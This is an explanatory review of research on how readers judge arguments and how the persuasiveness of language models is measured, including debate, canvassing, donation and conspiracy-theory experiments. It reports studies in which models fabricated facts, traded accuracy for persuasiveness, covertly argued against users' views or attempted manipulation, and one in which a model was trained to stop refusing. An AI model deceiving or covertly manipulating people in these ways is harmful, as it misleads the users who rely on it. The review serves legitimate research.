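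Larger experiments suggest that readers respond to some flaws in evidence. In one, 468 American and British adults judged claims such as that playing computer games improves people's sense of direction. The evidence for a claim like this was either a study in which 78 per cent of 314 people had benefited or one in which 35 per cent of 46 had. Other claims were backed by a professor, either in the relevant field or in an irrelevant one such as linguistics. The better evidence raised acceptance by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, and the worse evidence raised it by 0.15. The difference was significant among the British participants but not among the Americans.

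Across 18 groups of participants in experiments of this kind (3,345 people from several countries), the average correlation between evidence quality and acceptance of the claim is about 0.21. If half of all readers accept a claim, this means that roughly 60 per cent of those given the better evidence accept it, compared with 40 per cent of those given the worse evidence.

These readers had an easier task than the students in Nijmegen. In the British and American experiment, each person saw good and bad evidence for different claims one after another, which makes a small sample or a professor from an irrelevant field stand out. The faults were also easy to see, in a number or a job title, whereas the Nijmegen students had to work out for themselves that tutorials might have raised the grades. But the hotel school was almost as easy to notice as the professor of linguistics, so the small number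 of students in Nijmegen may explain part of the difference.

### Arguments for what the reader already believes

The researchers had chosen those claims because people had no firm opinion about them, but people often do have firm opinions about political claims. In the experiments in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, people first stated their beliefs about eight claims and later rated arguments about them. The good arguments explained why their conclusion was true, while the bad ones offered no explanation and contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to authority. Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* that whether an argument agreed with people's beliefs affected their ratings more than its quality did.

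In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency among 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration. Participants thought the arguments that matched their own attitude towards immigrants were stronger, although everyone was judging the same texts.

Prior beliefs seem to affect how people judge arguments more than party loyalty does. *Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* reports three studies of climate arguments with 3,000 people in total. The researchers varied an argument's logic independently of which side it took. When the arguments appeared in a neutral setting, prior beliefs dominated people's judgements, and partisanship and logic had smaller effects. Surrounding the arguments with partisan attacks did not increase partisan bias or make people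 reason worse, and it made them rely less on their prior beliefs.

In one study, a simple warning about logic improved people's judgements whatever their beliefs and politics. This suggests that many readers can recognise faulty reasoning but do not look for it unprompted. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment on labels first read a short introduction to fallacies, and they too rated sound comments well above fallacious ones when they saw no label. People reading a leaflet or talking to a chatbot seldom get such a reminder.

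Rating an argument more highly when we agree with its conclusion need not be a simple error. Singmann (2025) proposes that an argument for something we believe reminds us of other things in its favour, which then serve as additional support. For example, Ruth didn't say in her leaflet whether drivers would obey the new signs, but a reader who already favours the lower limit may remember a nearby town where traffic did slow down. She then rates the leaflet's argument together with that memory, which makes a stronger case than the leaflet alone.

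She is right to take the town into account when deciding whether to support the limit. But her rating then measures what she already knew as well as what the leaflet told her, so it is a poor measure of the leaflet. She may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose she was 80 per cent confident before reading because of the town. If remembering it now makes the leaflet seem more convincing, and so raises her confidence, she has counted the town once in her prior belief and again as part of the argument. By Bayes' rule, she should change her confidence only in response to what is new in the leaflet.

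Her extra knowledge cannot make every kind of argument good either. If the leaflet's argument had been that the limit must be right because its opponents are selfish, that would have been a bad reason whatever she remembered about a nearby town.

### Who catches fallacies, and which ones

Some people are better than others at judging arguments they agree with, and liking to think is not what distinguishes them. In an online study, 1,325 Finns rated fifty fallacious arguments about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. The instructions told them to be objective and to consider only how well each argument justified its conclusion. On a scale from 1, for very poorly justified, to 5, for very well justified, the average ratings were:

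| Fallacy | Rating |
|---|---|
| Attacking the people who hold a view | 1.7 |
| Appealing to what is natural | 2.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 2.4 |
| Treating a lack of evidence as proof | 2.6 |
| Predicting a slide into disaster without grounds | 2.7 |

Participants rated fallacies supporting their own side 2.63 on average, and those supporting the other side 1.98. For a typical set of fallacies on one side of one topic, participants' attitudes explained 21 per cent of the variation in ratings, while their thinking styles and grasp of scientific reasoning together explained 7 per cent.

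People who said they were willing to change their minds when the evidence went against them did best, as did those who knew, for example, that correlation does not establish cause. These traits helped most with fallacies on the participant's own side. Need for cognition made no difference to the overall ratings once the researchers controlled for the other traits, and it helped people reject only fallacies on the other side. People who enjoy thinking may spend much of that thought finding fault with opponents, which may be one reason need for cognition had so little effect in the replications. However, the replications used a single topic and did not separate students by their view of it.

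The evidence on humility is less consistent. Montez and Harwood (2025), in *Facilitating and Hindering Accurate Perceptions of Argument Strength*, tested 308 people and found that those who readily admit they might be wrong were better at telling strong political arguments from weak ones. In the Finnish study, the same trait was only very weakly related to spotting fallacies. The Finnish participants may have been unusually good readers, since many were recruited through university mailing lists and most said they knew something about analysing arguments.

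So readers are most likely to notice a flaw when it is obvious in the text and they do not favour the conclusion. They are often put off by an insult in place of a reason, a benefit nobody wants, or a professor cited outside their own subject. They are much more likely to overlook another explanation for a rise in grades, or to accept an unsupported prediction, especially when doing so helps their own side. Careful reading alone will not expose an invented statistic like Owen's.

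How much a change of mind reveals about an argument's quality therefore depends on which kinds of flaw are common. Suppose half of all arguments are sound, and careful readers accept 80 per cent of the sound ones, 20 per cent of those with an obvious flaw and 80 per cent of those with a hidden flaw. An accepted argument then has an 80 per cent chance of being sound if every flaw is obvious, but only a 50 per cent chance, the same as before it was read, if every flaw is hidden. If writers learned to remove obvious flaws but left hidden ones, the chance would fall from 80 towards 50 per cent, even if readers remained just as careful.

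## How the persuasiveness of language models is measured on people

Researchers measure the persuasiveness of language models by recording how people respond to the models' arguments, and seldom ask anyone to judge whether the arguments are sound. They record these responses in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same text.

### Raw change and the control group

The simplest measure is *raw change*, a person's rating after the persuasion attempt minus their rating before it. It requires no control group, but it includes any drift in ratings that would have happened without the attempt.

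The problem can be severe when researchers test a chatbot on people who start out opposed to a claim. Suppose one team tests chatbot A on a cross-section of a city's residents, while another tests chatbot B only on residents who rated their agreement with the lower speed limit at 30 or below. Each team also has a control group of similar residents chat about cooking. The average results are:

| | Before | After | Raw change | Change in control group | Persuasive effect |
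|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A, cross-section | 50 | 60 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Chatbot B, opponents only | 20 | 34 | 14 | 8 | 6 |

Chatbot B had the larger raw change but the smaller effect. Some residents qualified for its test only because they gave an unusually low rating that day, and their next rating was closer to their normal opinion. The same thing happened in the control group, whose ratings rose by 8 points even though it heard no argument. Without control groups, the teams would have ranked the two chatbots in the wrong order.

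Control groups sometimes read a neutral text. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, an early series of experiments, messages by language models moved readers about 2 to 4 points further than neutral text did on a scale from 0 to 100. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Those who read arguments by GPT-4, by then an old model, did not change their attitudes detectably more than those who read neutral text.

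### Anthropic's study of 2024

In April 2024 the AI company Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are out of date and later studies have fixed several of its weaknesses.

In an Anthropic study, people rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour, and rated the claim again. The argument's score was the average change in rating among three readers. There were 56 claims on 28 topics, such as ethical rules for space exploration, on which the researchers expected few people to have firm views. For comparison, three participants per claim wrote arguments, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. In all, 3,832 people took part. The human arguments scored highest, but not significantly higher than those of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's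 best model. Newer models scored higher than older ones of the same class.

As a control, Anthropic showed people arguments against undisputed facts, such as that water freezes at 0°C. Readers hardly changed their answers, so random clicking cannot explain much of the change on the other claims. But the control is a weak check on whether answers drift on their own, because someone who has never thought about ethics in space might well answer differently a minute later, unlike someone who is certain about the freezing point of water.

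The models wrote under four prompts. The prompt that let them make up facts and sources scored highest for persuasiveness overall, though this permission can hardly have made the arguments better.

Anthropic acknowledged that some participants may have reported larger shifts because they thought the researchers wanted them to, and that others may have stayed close to their first rating to be consistent. Most people either kept the same rating or raised it by one point. One point on a seven-point scale is a sixth of the range, so readers who had moved only slightly had to report either no change or a fairly large one. The study tested only single messages by writers who were not experts in persuasion, and it did not follow up with participants or observe their behavior.

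Anthropic released the data, and Dalmiere and colleagues later used it to train a small model. They had first trained the model on conspiracy texts so that it would stop refusing to write persuasively. Training on the arguments made its texts more persuasive, by 0.30 standard deviations. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring arguments over low-scoring ones for the same claim, which made no further difference. This may be because so few people read each argument that a high score could have depended as much on who happened to read it as on what it said.

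### Ratings, verdicts and a pooled average

Researchers can also ask people how convincing a text is instead of measuring their opinions twice. But a resident whose support for the lower speed limit is already 95 out of 100 may call Ruth's leaflet very convincing without changing their opinion. Another may rate it highly because they think it would convince other people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) warn in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* that such ratings may overstate how persuasive a message is.

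Their meta-analysis combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders. They still had to include two comparisons that used ratings of how effective a message seemed. Others used changes in attitude, support for a policy, intentions, or how often people accepted a persuader's answer in a quiz. To combine these measures, they divided each difference between model and human by the *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

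The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Answers on the 0 to 100 attitude scale in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) had a standard deviation of about 26 points, so an advantage of 0.02 standard deviations would be about half a point on that scale.

About three-quarters of the variation in the results behind this average reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message rather than a conversation. In Hölbling and colleagues' analysis, model, format and topic together explained 82 per cent of the variation between studies, and the models did comparatively better in conversations than in single messages. But the same analysis implied that the GPT-3 generation was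 more persuasive than the GPT-4 generation. The researchers caution that, with only 12 results, the analysis may have been fitting noise.

In a judged debate, people decide which side argued better. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, had Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, debate 20 experienced human debaters in 100 written contests of six turns each. Five raters, who didn't know who the debaters were, picked a winner for each debate and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions of quality. The model won 51.2 per cent of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It generally beat the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but only matched them on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality.

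A side can win a debate because the other side was worse, and a rater can admire an argument without accepting its conclusion. In these debates, however, the raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they had picked. They may have picked the side that persuaded them, or they may have picked it for other reasons and then adjusted their opinions to match.

### Debating champions and professional canvassers

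Few of these comparisons tested a model against people who were both skilled at persuasion and well paid to succeed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did so in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They released the study in June 2026 and revised it in November.

In the first three experiments, people rated a British policy proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a model or a human, and rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell people whether they were talking to a model or a human. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and were instructed to persuade by providing information.

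The human persuaders included ordinary crowd workers, the best performers in an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the policies that everyone argued for and were paid to research them. The canvassers had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations. Everyone except the ordinary crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

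| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on which group of humans they talked to. Everyone in this comparison began as an opponent, so drift like that in the chatbot B example should affect all the groups about equally and cannot easily explain the gap.

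The researchers then tried to help the humans catch up. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared humans and models within each experiment, the models' lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it.

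Limiting the models' speed and length made a bigger difference. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in less than a second. In the second, some of the models had to keep roughly to the debaters' length and speed, and they did no better than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Shorter messages also contained fewer facts, so this test does not separate the effect of speed from that of content.

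The score measures a whole conversation rather than any one argument. A debater who makes three excellent points may persuade someone less than a model that makes thirty fair ones, so the result doesn't mean that the models' individual arguments were better than the champions'.

### What people do

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so researchers also observe behaviour. In the fourth experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The model was instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

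Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the model, and those who donated gave larger amounts. But only £1 was at stake, so the result may not carry over to large or regular donations.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured whether shoppers chose a sponsored book and whether they then kept it instead of taking a $1 bonus. After the researchers explained how the system had promoted certain books, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points among those a chatbot had tried to persuade. It fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance, among those who had only seen the sponsored books placed prominently in search results. Some shoppers seem to have trusted the chatbot's recommendation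 only while they thought it was impartial, which a count of sales before the explanation would not have shown.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report from the same research that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. Conversations dense with information, which change attitudes most, were less effective at getting people to act. Ranking models or methods by belief change may therefore give a different order from ranking them by what people do.

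In experiments before recent elections, chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. About one in 25 people in the United States and one in 10 in the other two countries changed how they said they would vote. David Rand, a senior author on the research, pointed out in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that voting intentions are not the same as actual votes.

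### Polite answers, different scales and fading effects

Participants who guess what an experiment is about may give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. A control group does not remove this effect if only the treated group hears someone argue for a position.

Two findings suggest that demand effects are limited. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a study by Mummolo and Peterson, with a sample of more than 12,000, in which telling participants the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that people changed their views less when they learned that a chatbot intended to persuade them. If they were changing their views mainly to please the researchers, learning this should not have reduced the change.

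Later ratings are a further check, since people are less likely to remember or care what an experimenter wanted months before. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. For their study of experts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 rated the same policies again. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

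Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by participants giving the answers they thought researchers wanted, or by inattention. This argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 points may have reflected sincere changes of opinion that faded, or partly politeness that ended with the session. The fading doesn't reveal much about the quality of the arguments, because people can forget a good reason.

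The follow-up also bears on whether people had considered what the models told them. The models' long, fast messages may have left little time to look for faults. If so, the elaboration likelihood model predicts that the models' effect would fade faster than the humans'. Instead, about 14 per cent of the models' original effect remained, compared with about 5 per cent of the humans', but the estimate for the humans was so imprecise that this comparison is only weak evidence.

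The limits of the scale may also affect comparisons, because people who already support a policy have less room to move up. In the study of experts, the models' lead over the humans was 8.7 points among people who started fairly opposed to the policy (at the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among people who started fairly supportive (at the 75th).

### Eight weeks outside the survey

In survey experiments, people agree to spend several minutes talking with a partner who is trying to change their mind. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models this way on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

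Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used an unmodified one and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

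Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers, but they would be about 1 and 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 26. The same conversation can therefore look more than twice as persuasive on one scale as on another.

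The small effect of covert argument reflects both how often the policy came up and how persuasive the chatbot was when it did, so it is poor evidence that the chatbot's arguments were weak. Even an excellent argument will have no effect if the user never prompts the chatbot to make it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues that there is no sign in the wider world of the persuasive power that models show in studies. But an effect of a point or two would be hard to detect among everything else that influences public opinion.

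### Trying to persuade and succeeding

Some safety tests measure whether a model will try to persuade people. In the test from *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), an evaluator scores each of a model's messages 1 if it contains any attempt to persuade the user and 0 if not, whether or not anyone has changed their mind. Researchers can therefore test subjects such as terrorist recruitment, where it would be unethical to measure how many people a model could convince.

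*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on plainly harmful topics less than 10 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90 per cent of the time on a low reasoning setting and about 25 per cent on a higher one.

A model's willingness to persuade is separate from its success. It may refuse every harmful request and still be very persuasive on other topics, or comply with every request and convince nobody. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but Google found no evidence that it succeeded more often. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of belief change had roughly doubled, though there were too few data to establish whether the increase was real. The lack of evidence for greater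 success therefore doesn't show that the models were equally persuasive.

### No independent judgement of the arguments

None of these scores includes a judgement from outside the audience of how well the arguments support their conclusions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people to rate the strength of their partner's arguments, and the ratings were about 12 points lower when the models had to write briefly and slowly. But people who have just changed their minds may rate the arguments as strong because they were persuaded. In the donation experiment, people rated the model above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had tried to persuade them, from stirring their emotions to helping them plan a donation. The researchers suspect that these ratings partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

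The audience was also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Belluzzo and colleagues' 11 dimensions cover evidence and originality as well as style, but the same raters scored these dimensions, chose the winners and reported their own changes of opinion.

The study of experts came closest to an independent check by using automated fact-checking, which extracted factual claims from the conversations and looked them up on the web. Such fact-checking could expose Owen's invented figure of 71 per cent, but it would not catch the flaw that the Nijmegen researchers planted in their argument about grades, because each claim in that argument could be true. Someone would have to judge the reasoning to find that flaw, preferably without knowing how many people the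 message had persuaded.

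## Whether language models persuade by evidence or by manner

Researchers can't judge the reasoning in tens of thousands of conversations by hand, but they can test what makes the conversations persuasive. In a method called *ablation*, they remove one feature, such as the facts or the friendly tone, and check whether the conversations still persuade people. If a chatbot persuades mainly by giving reasons, it should be much less persuasive without them, but only slightly less persuasive when its replies are short or when people know what it is trying to do. Several large experiments have found roughly this pattern. They are the best evidence that people who change their minds after talking to a language model are responding to reasons.

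### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

In a study published in 2024 by the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, GPT-4 argued against a conspiracy theory with people who believed it and answered each person's own reasons for believing it. The conversations reduced belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in two experiments, and these large effects were essentially unchanged two months later. Earlier corrections of conspiracy theories had usually had modest effects, and many researchers thought that evidence could not change such beliefs because they met people's needs.

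The elaboration likelihood model predicts a lasting change when people have thought about the arguments. But the participants might also have deferred to a machine that the researchers had described as neutral, warmed to a patient listener, or given in to the amount of text. The same researchers later tested these explanations on 2,193 Americans in *Just the Facts*.

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. A model condensed this into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, before and after three rounds of conversation. The first experiment included 1,290 people, who started at about 82 on average. The researchers randomly assigned them to different versions of the conversation, all with GPT-4:

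| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard persuasive conversation | 10.9 points |
| Information only, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 points |
| Short replies | 13.8 points |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Persuasive aim disclosed beforehand | 9.1 points |
| No facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

Only the version without facts clearly differed from the standard one. Among people whose belief started above 50, 16.5 per cent ended below 50 after the standard conversation, compared with 5.7 per cent after the conversation without facts. Belief also fell by 13.3 points when the statement people rated left out the evidence they had cited, so it is unlikely that they were just conceding a detail while keeping the theory.

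In the second experiment, 903 people either talked to the newer GPT-5.2, read a single message that it had written for them, or chatted with it about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat. The single message had an estimated 79 per cent of the conversation's effect, so most of the effect did not require back-and-forth.

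The model's messages also suggest that it persuaded by giving reasons. When GPT-4 only had to inform, it made less effort to build rapport (1.4 standard deviations less, as rated by another model) but used about as much evidence and was just as persuasive. When it could not use facts, it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91 per cent of these conversations, its first message encouraged empathy, for instance with the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

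The researchers asked people whose belief had fallen what had persuaded them. Most mentioned facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. These self-reports are weaker evidence, because people often don't know what changed their minds, and it is more respectable to credit good facts than a confident tone.

Costello and colleagues pooled the second experiment with the two from 2024 and found that the effect grew by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI. But people whose trust was one standard deviation below average still moved 10.7 points more than the control group. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, likewise found that the effect persists when people think they are talking to a human. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces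 persuasive abilities* reports that models can be less persuasive when people think they are politically biased. This finding does not count against persuasion by reasons if a source's word is evidence, because people should then give less weight to unverifiable facts from a partisan.

### Election campaigns without facts

Conspiracy theories may be a special case, because believers have often heard little of the evidence against them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) removed the facts from conversations about candidates in national elections. Chatbots in these experiments moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

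When the researchers told the model to avoid facts and evidence, its persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by about 78 per cent in Poland, according to a summary of *Persuading voters*. The results for voting intentions are less consistent. In Canada, a conversation in favour of the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points with facts and 2.5 points without. But Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two approaches for his opponent Mark Carney, or for either of the main candidates in Poland. Few people change their vote after one conversation, so a real difference would be easier to miss in voting intentions than in ratings on a 100-point scale.

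### What goes missing along with the facts

The instruction to argue without facts told GPT-4 not to use counterevidence, alternative explanations, critical thinking or any other reason-based strategy, but still to make clear that it thought the theory was false. GPT-4 also almost stopped citing sources, doing so in 2 per cent of its first messages, compared with 80 per cent without the instruction. So this version would also have been less persuasive to someone who was swayed by the name of a respected institute without considering what it had found. Across conversations, belief fell more when GPT-4 cited sources and experts, and when it rebutted the person's claims with evidence.

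The version without facts may also have been unpleasant for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Someone who has just explained why the official account of an event makes no sense may think the chatbot is dodging the question if it replies only that the theory is false and that the victims' families are suffering. The experiment shows that facts, reasons and citations together matter, but researchers would have to remove them one at a time to find out which of them changes beliefs.

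The results for the other versions are less conclusive than they look in the table, because each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 to 7 points or so, which is more than half of the standard effect. Disclosing the model's aim, for example, might have reduced the effect by as much as 6 points or increased it by 2. Costello and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 97 per cent that each version with facts kept at least half the effect. So neither neutrality nor a friendly format is essential, but either could still add a few points to the effect.

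Something other than evidence also seems to persuade people a little. The first experiment had no control group, but if its participants' ratings would have drifted down by 1.4 points anyway, as in the second experiment, then the conversation without facts lowered belief by a further 2.4 points or so, about a quarter of the standard effect.

Even if people were responding to reasons, how far their beliefs moved is a poor measure of how good those reasons were. Someone whose belief in a theory falls from 80.5 to 69.6, as the average participant's did in the standard conversation, has responded as if the evidence against it had a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. The evidence that astronauts landed on the moon is much stronger. The researchers also sorted the model's claims by type, not by whether they were true. Other experiments have found that models can talk people into conspiracy theories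 as well as out of them.

### More claims, more persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested the role of information by adding it instead of taking it away. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 British participants (42,357 different people, since some took part more than once). The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The most basic was to be as persuasive as possible, and others described a technique, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values.

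The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values did worse than the basic instruction, and so did *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length. Psychologists and political scientists have recommended both techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that they may work better when humans use them, since people may see an AI as less empathic. A chatbot also has no personal experiences to share.

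To explain the difference between instructions, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call *information density*. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, or about 3 points for ten claims. Some models were told what the person thought and why, and some were also told the person's age, education and party, but tailoring the conversation in this way added only 0.43 points on average. Information about the person might be expected to help a manipulator more than knowledge of the subject.

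But the number of claims cannot fully explain differences in persuasiveness. The researchers also used the program that predicts belief change to choose among possible replies, which made the open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. This method added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim accounts for about 0.35 points, or 15 per cent of the gain. The program must also have been selecting replies for something the count does not capture. That could have been better reasoning or a more convincing manner, and the experiment does not show which.

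The results on conspiracy theories fit even less well with the simple rule that more claims persuade more. With short replies, GPT-4 used about half as many words and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. If each claim were worth 0.30 points, it should have been about 2.6 points less persuasive. Instead it was slightly more persuasive, and the plausible range in *Just the Facts* (from 1.5 points less persuasive to 6.9 points more) excludes a loss that large. The expert debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues coached made many more claims but gained little persuasiveness.

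One explanation is that claims have diminishing returns. The average political conversation contained only 5.6 claims, and the sixth reason for a policy probably persuades more than the twenty-sixth. Another is that GPT-4 left out its least relevant claims when it had to be brief. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount. The number of claims would then predict persuasion only to the extent that models that make more claims also include more that matter to the listener. Both explanations are compatible with persuasion by reasons, and the second fits it especially well, because a careful reader should respond more to one decisive fact than to ten marginal ones.

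### Persuasive and less accurate

If people were responding to evidence, it matters whether the evidence was true. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall it rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But the instruction to provide facts and evidence, which made models more persuasive, made the most persuasive ones less accurate:

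| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Other gains in persuasion also came with lower accuracy. Using the prediction program to choose replies lowered the open-source models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

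The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training. Such a conversation would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. It would contain 22.5 claims instead of 5.6, and 30 per cent of them would be inaccurate instead of 16 per cent. That amounts to about seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

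The inaccuracies need not have caused the extra persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the research, suggests another possibility in *How do AI models persuade?* A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and fall back on weaker material. Owen's leaflet writer might have done the same if an editor had asked for twenty statistics on speed limits and only twelve good ones existed.

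Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than when it had the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could be chance. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. At the average of 5.6 claims per conversation, that is about one extra inaccurate claim in every seven conversations, too few to reveal much about how well fabrications persuade. The test does show that telling this model to fabricate is not an easy way to make it more persuasive.

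It is better to compare all the conditions together. After adjusting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. So false claims were no more convincing than true ones, but they may have been less convincing, as we would expect if people could tell the two apart.

The result makes it harder to use persuasion as a measure of argument quality. If a developer makes a model more persuasive by having it offer more evidence, people may be responding to the evidence, as the first view says, but the arguments may also be getting worse because more of their premises are false.

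### Logical text and the central route

Models also argue in a logical style when nobody has asked them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations that began with Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work. One program played the user, in styles from argumentative to emotional, and one of five models replied. Another program labelled the persuasive techniques in a sample of the replies.

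All but 3 of 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique. The most common was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69 per cent of the models' replies but only 23 per cent of popular human comments on the same questions. People relied more than the models did on negative emotions and their own experience. The style varied by topic, and encouragement was much more common in conversations about mental health. When the researchers told the models to persuade, appeals to logic rose to 77 per cent of replies, while invitations to reflect on the question fell from about 21 per cent to 4 per cent.

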